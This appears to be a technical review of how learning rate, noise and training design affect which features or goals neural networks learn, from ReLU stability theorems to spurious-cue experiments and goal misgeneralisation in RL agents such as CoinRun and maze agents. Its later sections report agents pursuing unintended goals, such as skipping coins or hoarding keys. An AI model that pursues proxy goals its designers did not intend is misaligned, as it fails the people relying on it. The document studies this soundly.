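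- *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) allows several inputs and again finds that larger steps can favour smoother functions. It also identifies a function that networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well at any stable minimum, unless the step size shrinks towards zero. A network with two hidden layers can compute the same function at a stable minimum. Which functions a step size rules out therefore depends on the architecture.
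- *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) considers noisy training data. It proves that, at stable solutions with one input, the gap between training error and test error vanishes as the data grow, as long as the test inputs lie strictly inside the range of the training data. In this setting, large steps do not converge to a perfect fit. The step size is then no longer choosing between equally good solutions, since it also affects how closely the model fits the data.
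- *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studies stable solutions when there are many inputs. The "curse" in the title is the usual name for problems where the data needed for a good fit grow extremely fast with the number of inputs.

The last result limits how far one can extrapolate from the others. A guarantee for networks with one input may not carry over to an image classifier, which has thousands of inputs.

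### Sparse features in deep networks

For deep networks, there are experiments but no comparable theorems. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, studied a common training schedule that keeps the step size large for a long time and then lowers it. The training loss often levels off during the large-step phase, but staying in that phase longer still leads to a better model once the step size drops.

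Andriushchenko and colleagues first rewrite SGD exactly as full-batch gradient descent on randomly perturbed labels. The size of the perturbation is proportional to the square root of the loss, so the noise disappears if training fits the data quickly but persists if large steps keep the iterates oscillating at a high loss. Earlier theory shows that in diagonal linear networks, such noise shrinks the coefficients that the sparsest solution doesn't need. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens in general, with the noise reducing how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs wherever the data allow it.

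To test this, they measured the average share of a layer's units that are active on an input, counting units with nearly identical activity as one. They trained DenseNets, a type of deep image network, on three collections of small images with minibatches of 256. In a basic setting on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes, test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large steps. In a late layer, typically 50–60% of units were active and distinct after training with small steps, compared with 10–20% with larger ones.

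This shows that networks trained with different step sizes can differ in the features they compute, as well as in accuracy. It doesn't show that finite steps alone cause the difference. In the diagonal networks, the effect required both large steps and noise. Training time is another possible cause. In a smaller experiment with three-layer networks, all the runs reached the same training loss after 10,000 steps but had different test losses. Because every run took the same number of steps, the large-step runs covered far more training time. In image networks trained with small steps, the early and middle layers also stayed close to their random starting values, as one would expect if those runs had not trained for long enough.

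Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error. Counting active units also doesn't show which cues those units respond to, so a network that became sparse could have kept either the intended cue or a misleading one.

### When gradient descent stays close to gradient flow

If gradient descent follows nearly the same path as gradient flow, the two will usually end with nearly the same function. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) gives conditions for the paths to stay close, using a standard theorem about how the errors of Euler's method accumulate.

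The crucial quantity is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, not the largest. Where that eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downward in some direction, and two nearby paths tend to separate along it. Let −m be a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, and let T be the training time. To stay within a fixed distance of gradient flow, it is enough for η to be below a limit that depends on m as follows:

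| Shape of the loss | How the limit on η changes with T |
|---|---|
| Curves upward in every direction (m < 0) | Constant |
| Convex, but may be flat in places (m = 0) | Proportional to 1/T |
| Curves downward somewhere (m > 0) | Proportional to m/(e^(mT) − 1) |

With T = 10, raising m from 0 to 1 lowers the limit about 2,200-fold. So in the worst case, gradient descent on a non-convex loss stops following gradient flow almost immediately unless its steps are exponentially small.

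Elkabetz and Cohen argue that neural networks are usually far from this worst case. They study networks with linear or ReLU units that start with weights near zero. Gradient flow keeps the sizes of the layers balanced in these networks, so the smallest eigenvalue along its path is only moderately negative. This eigenvalue approaches zero or becomes positive as the model fits its data. They call these paths "roughly convex".

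For deep linear networks, this leads to a full guarantee that gradient descent tracks gradient flow closely enough to reach the global minimum. But the permitted step size is extremely small, about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for three layers even under the most favourable conditions the theorem allows.

Elkabetz and Cohen trained small networks on handwritten digits with a step size of η = 0.001, then repeated each run with step sizes 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. At equal training time, the loss curves barely differed, and the distance between runs was small compared with the distance each had travelled from its starting point. This held for fully connected networks with linear and ReLU units, and the results for convolutional networks were similar.

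These comparisons suggest that taking discrete steps hardly matters in some ordinary settings. But at η = 0.001 the stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, is 2,000, and networks this small probably never came near it. When the sharpness does reach 2/η, as in Regis and Chewi's runs, gradient descent and gradient flow follow different paths. In the two-cue model, gradient descent gives almost the same result as gradient flow at η = 0.1 but a different one at η = 0.4.

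Elkabetz and Cohen compared losses and weights, but not predictions on new inputs. Models with similar weights usually make similar predictions, at least on inputs like those in training, but models with very different weights can also make the same predictions. For example, the predictions of the model abx depend only on the product of the weights a and b.

### Does flatness predict behaviour?

Many researchers have attributed the benefits of large steps to flatness. They argue that large steps lead to flatter minima, which generalise better because small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly there. The stability limit supports the claim that large steps lead to flatter minima, but whether flatter minima generalise better is disputed.

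The best-known objection comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Doubling all the weights that lead into a ReLU unit and halving those that lead out of it changes the curvature of the loss but leaves the network's output the same for every input. Larger factors can make the minimum as sharp as one likes. Since the sharp and flat versions compute the same function, they generalise equally well, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a model generalises.

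Mulayoff and colleagues' proof partly answers the rescaling objection. Rescaling can always make a function's minimum sharper, but it cannot make it flatter than a floor set by the function. A measured sharpness of 100 may therefore reflect only uneven weights, but a sharpness of 3 rules out every function whose floor is above 3. The objection refutes the claim that sharp minima must generalise badly, but not the claim that large steps exclude some functions. The excluded functions are not necessarily the bad ones, and in the two-cue model, whether they are depends entirely on which cue the designers intended.

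Experiments on trained networks give mixed results. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue in DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger minibatches led to sharper solutions, as the flatness view predicts. But networks trained with explicit regularisation tended to be sharper yet generalised better. The paper concludes that this eigenvalue is a poor predictor of generalisation.

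Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, question whether researchers should use this eigenvalue as a measure of generalisation at all. They point to earlier work in which its correlation with test performance no longer held when the optimiser changed from SGD to Adam. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite their paper for the finding that full-batch gradient descent with large steps, unlike SGD, can reach flat solutions that don't generalise well. This resembles the result in diagonal linear networks, where large steps helped only with minibatch noise.

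Another problem is that the stability limit applies to the step size in use when training ends, which engineers have usually lowered by then. The final limit may therefore be too loose to exclude anything. Andriushchenko and colleagues make this criticism of explanations based on stability alone, which leave out the earlier large-step phase. For example, in the two-cue run that switched from η = 0.4 to 0.1, the final share of 0.82 was due to the first 20 steps, and no limit on the final minimum would have predicted it.

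More recent results haven't settled the dispute. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a formula that closely tracks the largest eigenvalue in smooth networks, and finds that it is associated with performance on test data. About 90% of the 317 solutions examined had low values. The rest had very sharp minima and badly distorted boundaries between classes. This is evidence that extreme sharpness can be a warning sign, but weaker evidence about whether moderate differences in sharpness matter.

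Tests on data from a different source are more relevant to misgeneralisation. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) trained two image networks on one collection of photographs, CINIC, tested them on another, CIFAR, and compared two ways of choosing which stage of training to keep. Choosing the stage with the smallest top eigenvalue gave accuracies of 55.4% and 56.4% for the two networks. The paper's own criterion picked much earlier stages and gave 56.9% and 56.8%. Differences of 1.5 and 0.4 points in single comparisons are weak evidence against flatness, particularly from a paper proposing a rival measure. The test also compares stages of the same run rather than runs with different step sizes, and accuracy on new photographs doesn't show which cue a network used to classify them.

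## Do larger steps change which cue a classifier relies on?

In most of the image classifiers researchers have tested, larger steps shift the network from an easy, misleading cue towards the one its designers intended. However, most of these experiments used minibatches, so they can't show that finite steps alone cause the shift. Their training data also usually included some images in which the two cues disagreed, whereas many cases of goal misgeneralisation have no such examples in training.

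A typical experiment trains a classifier on images with two cues. An easy cue, such as the background, predicts the right label for most training images, while a harder cue, such as the object's shape, always predicts it. Researchers then test the classifier on images where the easy cue no longer predicts the label. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin is a similar case. A classifier doesn't plan or act, so its choice of cue is only a stand-in for a learned goal, but it is the closest one that researchers have tested well.

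### Barsbey and colleagues' experiments

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, ran these tests on many datasets and networks. In six of the datasets, the strength of the easy cue was under the experimenters' control:

| Dataset | Intended cue | Easy cue | Conflicting training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
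| Parity | Whether a long string of bits has an odd number of 1s | The same for a shorter string | 10% |
| Moon-star | Shape | Position in the image | 10% |
| Coloured MNIST | Shape of a digit | Its colour | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object in a photograph | Handwritten digit paired with it | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object in a photograph | Type of image corruption | 10% |

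They trained each network at a constant learning rate, with minibatches of 100 and no penalty on large weights, until it classified every training example correctly. They repeated each run with at least three random seeds, and stopped raising the learning rate when a run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy. The easy cue was independent of the label in the test images, so a network that followed only that cue would score about 10% on the four image datasets with ten classes, and 50% on parity.

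The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy (%) across learning rates:

| Network | Coloured MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1 | 69.3–72.5 | 35.2–35.4 | 46.9–51.9 |
| Convolutional | 88.2–91.5 | 84.0–94.6 | 24.5–41.7 | 43.6–48.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5 | 85.4–95.6 | 26.2–47.5 | 35.2–47.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4 | 42.0–95.7 | 23.3–34.4 | 36.3–45.5 |
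| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.6–85.3 | 43.1–96.1 | 24.9–33.5 | 37.8–47.2 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. Small fully connected networks improved from 55.3% to 85.7% on parity and from 74.3% to 81.2% on moon-star. The small-step networks also classified every training example correctly, including those that contradicted the easy cue, so they must have fitted many of these exceptions without learning the intended rule well.

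The fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR is an exception, as its accuracy hardly changed with the learning rate. It had an easier version of the task, with 25% conflicting images, and its learning rate varied only tenfold, compared with 250-fold for ResNet-18. On Coloured MNIST and Double MNIST, the learning rate mattered most in the large residual networks.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which cue a network used, because a network can fail on MNIST-CIFAR simply by being bad at recognising photographs. Barsbey and colleagues therefore estimated how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. In Double MNIST, where the two cues occupy different pixels, networks trained with larger steps relied more on the intended digit.

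They found similar patterns in natural photographs. They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image network already trained on the million-plus photographs in ImageNet, to predict gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where hair colour is a misleading cue. Accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour that the network handled worst rose from 40.9% to 48.2% as the learning rate increased, so even the best setting got most of that group wrong. Larger steps also helped on Waterbirds, where the background suggests whether a bird lives on water or land.

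Networks trained with larger steps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet relied less on backgrounds and textures, even though nobody had planted a misleading cue in these datasets. To illustrate this for CIFAR, Barsbey and colleagues chose images that most large-step networks classified correctly and most small-step networks did not, so the examples are not typical.

### Noise, flatness and training time

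All of these results come from minibatch training, so larger steps also added more gradient noise. Barsbey and colleagues report no full-batch runs that would remove it, but they did compare the learning rate with other training settings. The next table gives the range of ResNet-18's test accuracy (%) as they varied each one:

| Setting | Coloured MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
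| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 88.1–96.4 | 24.3–47.5 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 85.4–96.6 | 26.0–46.2 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 85.6–95.7 | 25.9–46.4 |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 71.7–89.7 | 86.8–97.1 | 24.2–47.1 |
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 72.9–90.3 | 87.6–95.9 | 24.7–46.1 |
| Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples | 68.2–91.8 | 85.0–95.9 | 25.9–40.4 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 68.7–91.0 | 85.7–95.8 | 26.3–34.1 |
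| High learning rate, varying L2 penalty | 92.2–94.3 | 96.7–97.8 | 46.9–48.3 |

Other training settings affect accuracy about as much as the learning rate does. Changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties gave a best accuracy within three points of the best from changing the learning rate, and two of these settings beat it on Double MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues favour large learning rates because they most consistently produce networks that have this robustness and still work after losing many of their units.

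The batch size comparison is the most informative about discretisation. Shrinking the batch adds noise without changing the step size, but it also changes the small-step penalty and the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. The benefit could therefore come from noise or from how finite steps interact with minibatches. Momentum is a less independent comparison because it lengthens the steps, much as a higher learning rate does.

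Sharpness-aware training is designed to find flat minima. It did almost as well as a high learning rate on two datasets, but on MNIST-CIFAR it reached only 34.1%, compared with 47.5% for the high learning rate. Flatness therefore probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of high learning rates.

Differences in the amount of training are a smaller problem. The runs stopped at equal training accuracy, not after equal training time. But when Barsbey and colleagues continued training ResNet-18 on Coloured MNIST until the loss fell below 0.00001, its test accuracy hardly changed at either low or high learning rates, so stopping too early doesn't explain why the small-step networks did worse.

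Large steps also had most of their effect early. In one experiment, ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, which later dropped to 0.001. When the drop came by step 1,000, after two passes through the data, the model got almost the full benefit of training at 0.1 throughout. As in the two-cue example, a brief period of large steps left a lasting change. The stability limit at the final learning rate is probably too loose to explain that change.

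### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that relies on neither the modified loss nor the stability limit:

1. At any step size, the network learns the easy cue first. It classifies most training images correctly but gets the conflicting ones wrong.
2. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, which scales up the network's outputs and makes it more confident.
3. Cross-entropy loss penalises confident mistakes heavily and confident correct answers hardly at all, so the few conflicting images come to dominate the gradient.
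4. The resulting updates weaken the parts of the network that use the easy cue.

A small calculation shows how strong this reweighting can be. Suppose that a network with two classes follows only the easy cue, which is right for 975 of 1,000 training images and wrong for 25, the same proportions as in Coloured MNIST. Let k be the gap between its outputs for the two classes, which measures its confidence. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on each agreeing image and ln(1 + eᵏ) on each conflicting one. The two groups push k in opposite directions:

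| Confidence k | Loss per agreeing image | Loss per conflicting image | Conflicting images' share of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 6.5% |
| 3.66 | 0.025 | 3.69 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10.0 | 99.8% |

The pushes balance at k = ln 39, or about 3.66, where the network gives the easy cue's answer a probability of 97.5%. If k were the only parameter, gradient flow would approach this value without passing it. A large step can overshoot it, and the conflicting images then push the network away from the easy cue.

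A real network can also memorise the conflicting images one by one, which removes their losses but leaves the network relying on the easy cue. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this happens with small steps.

In the ResNet-18 runs, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of minibatch loss that came from conflicting images during training. This correlation fits the mechanism but doesn't prove it, because a higher learning rate could raise both quantities independently. Focal loss, which directly gives difficult examples more weight, also made networks more robust, but it helped less than large steps on MNIST-CIFAR.

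The results with Adam are evidence against one alternative explanation, implicit gradient regularisation. Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern with Adam at its common settings. At those settings, the full-batch small-step correction usually favours steep slopes instead of penalising them, so if it were responsible, Adam should have weakened or reversed the effect.

They also tested an earlier explanation from Puli and colleagues, that large steps make the losses on agreeing and conflicting images more equal. Instead, small steps made the losses slightly more equal on Coloured MNIST and far more equal on Double MNIST.

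Two theoretical papers from 2026 support the first step of the mechanism but complicate the later steps. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a model initially learns a misleading feature faster if the feature is stronger and common in the data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a two-layer ReLU network trained with minibatches. However, it finds that the network can start learning the real feature while it is still learning the misleading one. In its experiments, the network also kept the misleading feature after learning the real one.

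### Experiments on noise and oscillation

Several years earlier, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) had shown in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* that the learning rate can change the order in which a network learns different patterns. They added a 7 × 7 pixel patch to CIFAR-10 images, and a network could identify the class by memorising the patch. About 20% of the training images had only a photograph, 16% had only a patch, and 64% had both.

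With a small learning rate, a Wide-ResNet learned the patch very quickly. It reached only 70% accuracy on photographs without patches, compared with about 83% for a small-step network trained on the full original dataset. The network that learned the patch quickly had apparently learned little about the objects in images that also contained a patch. With a large learning rate that dropped at the 30th pass through the data, the network learned the patch only after the drop.

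This effect doesn't require large steps. Li and colleagues trained a third network with small steps but added noise to its internal signals until the 30th pass, and it also ignored the patch until then. Their proof likewise adds Gaussian noise to the gradient, and this noise prevents the network from memorising the patch-like pattern early. Their work is therefore better evidence for the role of noise than for that of discretisation.

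In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which removes minibatch noise. They tracked the loss on every training image and found small groups of images whose losses swung in opposite directions. For example, many images with a bright blue sky show planes, but others show birds or other objects. One step makes the network more likely to label any sky image a plane, which lowers the loss on planes and raises it on the other sky images. The next step does the reverse. They call such features opposing signals and also found them in text, where a colon often comes before either the word "the" or a new line.

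They argue that these swings gradually weaken the misleading cue. When the network relies on the sky to predict "plane", the gradients from sky images without planes grow and those from plane images shrink, so the images without planes dominate the next step, much as in the reweighting mechanism.

To test this, Rosenfeld and Risteski trained VGG-11, another image network, once with ordinary gradient descent and once with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow. They measured the size of the network's internal response to opposing signals, such as a plain block of sky colour. The two runs were very similar until gradient descent reached the edge of stability. The response then slowly declined under gradient descent but kept growing under gradient flow.

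This is unusually direct evidence that discretisation itself can weaken a misleading cue. There was no minibatch noise, and the runs began to differ only once gradient descent started to oscillate, so a general difference in training time is an unlikely explanation. But the strength of an internal response is an indirect measure of behaviour. The comparison doesn't show how often each network would mislabel a bird against the sky or miss a plane on a runway.

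Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) also isolated the effect of the edge of stability in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They started runs from the same partly trained network and made them either enter or leave that regime. Being at the edge sped up learning on some groups of training examples and slowed it on others. A group benefited only if its gradient aligned with the sharpest direction of the loss. When they replaced the move along that direction with a random move of the same length, the advantage disappeared.

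A group also had to keep producing a substantial gradient. With cross-entropy, groups that the network already classifies confidently stop producing one, and the advantage moves to examples with unusual outputs. This is consistent with the idea that a few badly fitted examples can steer training. However, the experiment concerns how fast the network learns different training examples, and faster learning on a group doesn't show which cue the network uses to classify it.

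### When the cues never conflict

In the coin experiment, nothing in training contradicted the rule "go to the end", so following that rule was enough to succeed in training. In the datasets where Barsbey and colleagues controlled the easy cue, by contrast, at least 2.5% of training examples conflicted with it. A network could not fit those data using the easy cue alone, so it had to learn the intended cue or memorise the exceptions.

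The reweighting mechanism then has no effect, because no examples conflict with the easy cue. If we remove the 25 conflicting images from the earlier calculation, greater confidence always lowers the loss, so large steps only make the network more confident in that cue. Opposing signals also depend on examples where using the cue raises the loss.

Even so, large steps can sometimes teach a network a second cue that agrees with the first. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, proved this for a two-layer network trained on data with a strong cue and a weak one. Their simplest case has a single training example that contains both cues, so the cues never conflict and there is no minibatch noise. With small steps, the network uses the strong cue to fit the example, and its response to the weak cue stays near its random starting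 strength. With large steps, the network's output keeps oscillating around its target, and the network learns the weak cue as well.

The reason is that the errors on either side of the target don't cancel. Suppose that the strong cue supplies almost all of the output, s, and that the target is 1. With squared-error loss, each step multiplies the strong cue's weight by 1 + a(1 − s), where a is proportional to η. If a is 1.2, s alternates between 0.53 and 1.30. The weight has to return to its starting value every two steps, so the two errors e₁ and e₂, each equal to 1 − s, must satisfy

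(1 + ae₁)(1 + ae₂) = 1

which rearranges to

e₁ + e₂ = −ae₁e₂

Since the errors have opposite signs, their sum is positive. Here the errors are 0.47 and −0.30, so the output averages about 0.92, below its target.

This shortfall slowly strengthens the weak cue. If the weak cue has a fifth of the strong cue's magnitude, its weight initially grows by about 0.8% every two steps, a rate that would multiply it by 100 in about 1,200 steps. Under gradient flow, learning stops once the strong cue fits the example. If both weights start at 0.01, the strong cue's weight has grown a hundredfold by then, and the weak cue's by only 20%.

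In this calculation, the weak cue stops growing when it supplies about 17% of the output, because the oscillation then dies out. The network can answer correctly when the strong cue is missing, but the strong cue still determines the answer when the two conflict. The earlier two-cue example also had no training data in which the cues conflicted, but its steps were large enough for the weak cue to narrowly outweigh the strong one.

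Lu and colleagues also trained a small network on 16 artificial examples, two of which lacked the strong cue. Averaged over five runs, test accuracy was 93.75% with η = 0.1 and 99.38% with η = 1.2. Each test set had 32 examples, so the network made ten errors in 160 with the smaller step size and one with the larger. Guessing on the 20 test examples that lacked the strong cue would also give ten errors on average. The experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the theorem, because the larger step size and the strength of the weak cue both exceeded what the theorem allows.

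The theorem assumes but doesn't prove that the oscillation continues. It also depends on squared-error loss, which treats an output of 1.3 as a mistake when the target is 1. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which never penalises a correct answer for being too confident. When the cues always agree, a network trained with cross-entropy can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in the strong cue. As it does, the errors that would have strengthened the weak cue shrink toward zero.

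## What decides which goal a reinforcement learning agent picks up?

Researchers have changed which goal a reinforcement learning agent learns by changing its training levels, its training objective, the order of its tasks and even its random seed. The main experiments did not compare step sizes, but they show what else can decide between two goals that both fit the training, and how large the effect of step size would have to be to stand out.

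### Levels where the goals come apart

In the coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels of a game called CoinRun. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Agents trained with it moved in 2% of levels skipped the coin much less often in new levels, and moving it in more of the training levels reduced the skipping further.

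An agent that runs to the end of a level often picks up the coin by accident, so how often it gets the coin is a poor guide to its goal. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental pickups by making the coin invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than this estimate implies. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. They think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran past coins and sometimes kept jumping against the final wall with the coin behind it. They scored their runs differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

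In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and in new mazes the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer always held the cheese.

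In a third game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need. Some even tried to reach the keys displayed in their own inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such a goal because they achieve it more often than the intended one.

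Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested what share of training levels must separate the intended goal from a substitute before an agent learns the intended one. They used three grid worlds modelled on these games. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly can still do badly on the intended one. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%.

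| Grid world | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. Training for substantially longer made agents slightly more robust in the dish world, so any test of step size in these worlds would have to keep training time equal.

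Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a condition under which misgeneralisation is possible. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the substitute goal loses nothing on the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy.

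The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of their analysis. Step size could affect which of the nearly optimal policies training reaches, which would be an implicit bias. It could also affect how close training gets to the best score in the time available, which would change ε.

### Changing the objective

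Ordinary training maximises the average score over the training levels, so rare levels count for little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with minimax regret training. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best possible score and its own. The aim of minimax regret training is to find the policy with the smallest regret on its own worst mix of levels.

The theory assumes that the policy can see everything about the level, so at least one policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including one that is almost entirely distinguishing levels. It cannot ignore the cheese, however rarely the cheese was away from the corner in the original training data.

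To approximate this, a second program looks for levels with high regret and makes the agent train on them more often. If the agent runs to the corner and misses the cheese, its regret is high, so it trains on more levels of that kind. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods taught agents to reach the cheese when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The most flexible method, which also edits existing levels, worked in all three worlds even at 0.001%, provided that it used the exact best score for each level.

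That is rarely possible, so a more realistic version estimates the best possible score from the highest score the agent has achieved so far. In the keys-and-chests world, agents seldom got a high score on a distinguishing level by chance, so this estimate was poor, and the same editing method did worse than ordinary training.

Both approaches need a way to obtain levels that distinguish the goals, and a correct reward on those levels. The editing method still worked when the original data contained no such levels, as long as its edits could create them. If no level available in training distinguishes the goals, neither objective favors the intended one.

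### The same training with a different seed

Langosco and colleagues created such a tie in a maze where the goal was a yellow line. In the test mazes, agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested they had learned the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and drew them in pure colours. Training an agent in it took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), instead of 40 hours.

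Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on 1,000 levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents went to the gem, though several had no clear preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Most agents remained competent, so they differed in their goals rather than in their ability to navigate.

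Part of the explanation is how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and training favours neither. An agent that uses the red channel can't see a green line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green channel sees a green line exactly as it saw the yellow line in training.

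Replacing the textured backgrounds with black ones made the results for red and green lines much more similar, as expected if the textures had made some channels more useful than others. When agents trained on black backgrounds had to choose between a red and a green line, about as many favoured red as green. Agents' choices in that test predicted 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

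However, the channel account is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel. They expected the agents to agree when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, but the agents split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and looked for unusual behaviour in 11 tests. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were visible in only one channel. Several of these behaviours appeared in just one of the 512 agents.

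An effect of step size would have to be larger than this variation between seeds to be detectable, so a single run at each step size would reveal almost nothing. If half of all agents prefer the red line at both of two step sizes, and a researcher trains 100 agents at each, the shares preferring it could still differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance. At 40 minutes per run, this comparison would take about 130 GPU hours in the simplified maze, and a fair test would take longer because the smaller steps would need more updates. Detecting a change in the frequency of one-in-500 outliers would require far more agents.

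### One goal or several?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's undecided agents show that an agent need not pursue just one of the available goals. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) studies a simple environment in which the designers could tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and their choice was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment.

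Langosco and colleagues found another kind of split, between the actor and the critic of their CoinRun agent. The critic's estimates of future reward rose sharply near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

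An agent with a mixture of goals can still make consistent choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents with PPO and tested whether their choices were consistent. In training, each agent had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence, for three million steps each. Some mazes contained a second object that had no effect on the reward.

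Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that had never been goals, which gave 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair.

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. If the scores of two objects are a and b, the predicted chance that the agent chooses the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). This works only if the agent's preferences are roughly transitive, so that an agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds also prefers crosses to diamonds. Nothing in training required this consistency, but scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

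Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. But an agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour over shape, so neither result supports a general rule. The cue an agent follows depends on the particular objects and how they appear in its input.

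### Early goals persist

Brown and Young found that agents trained on one goal and then another still preferred, on average, features of the first goal. For example, an agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds.

If an agent first learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two goals could change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect if they had nothing in common.

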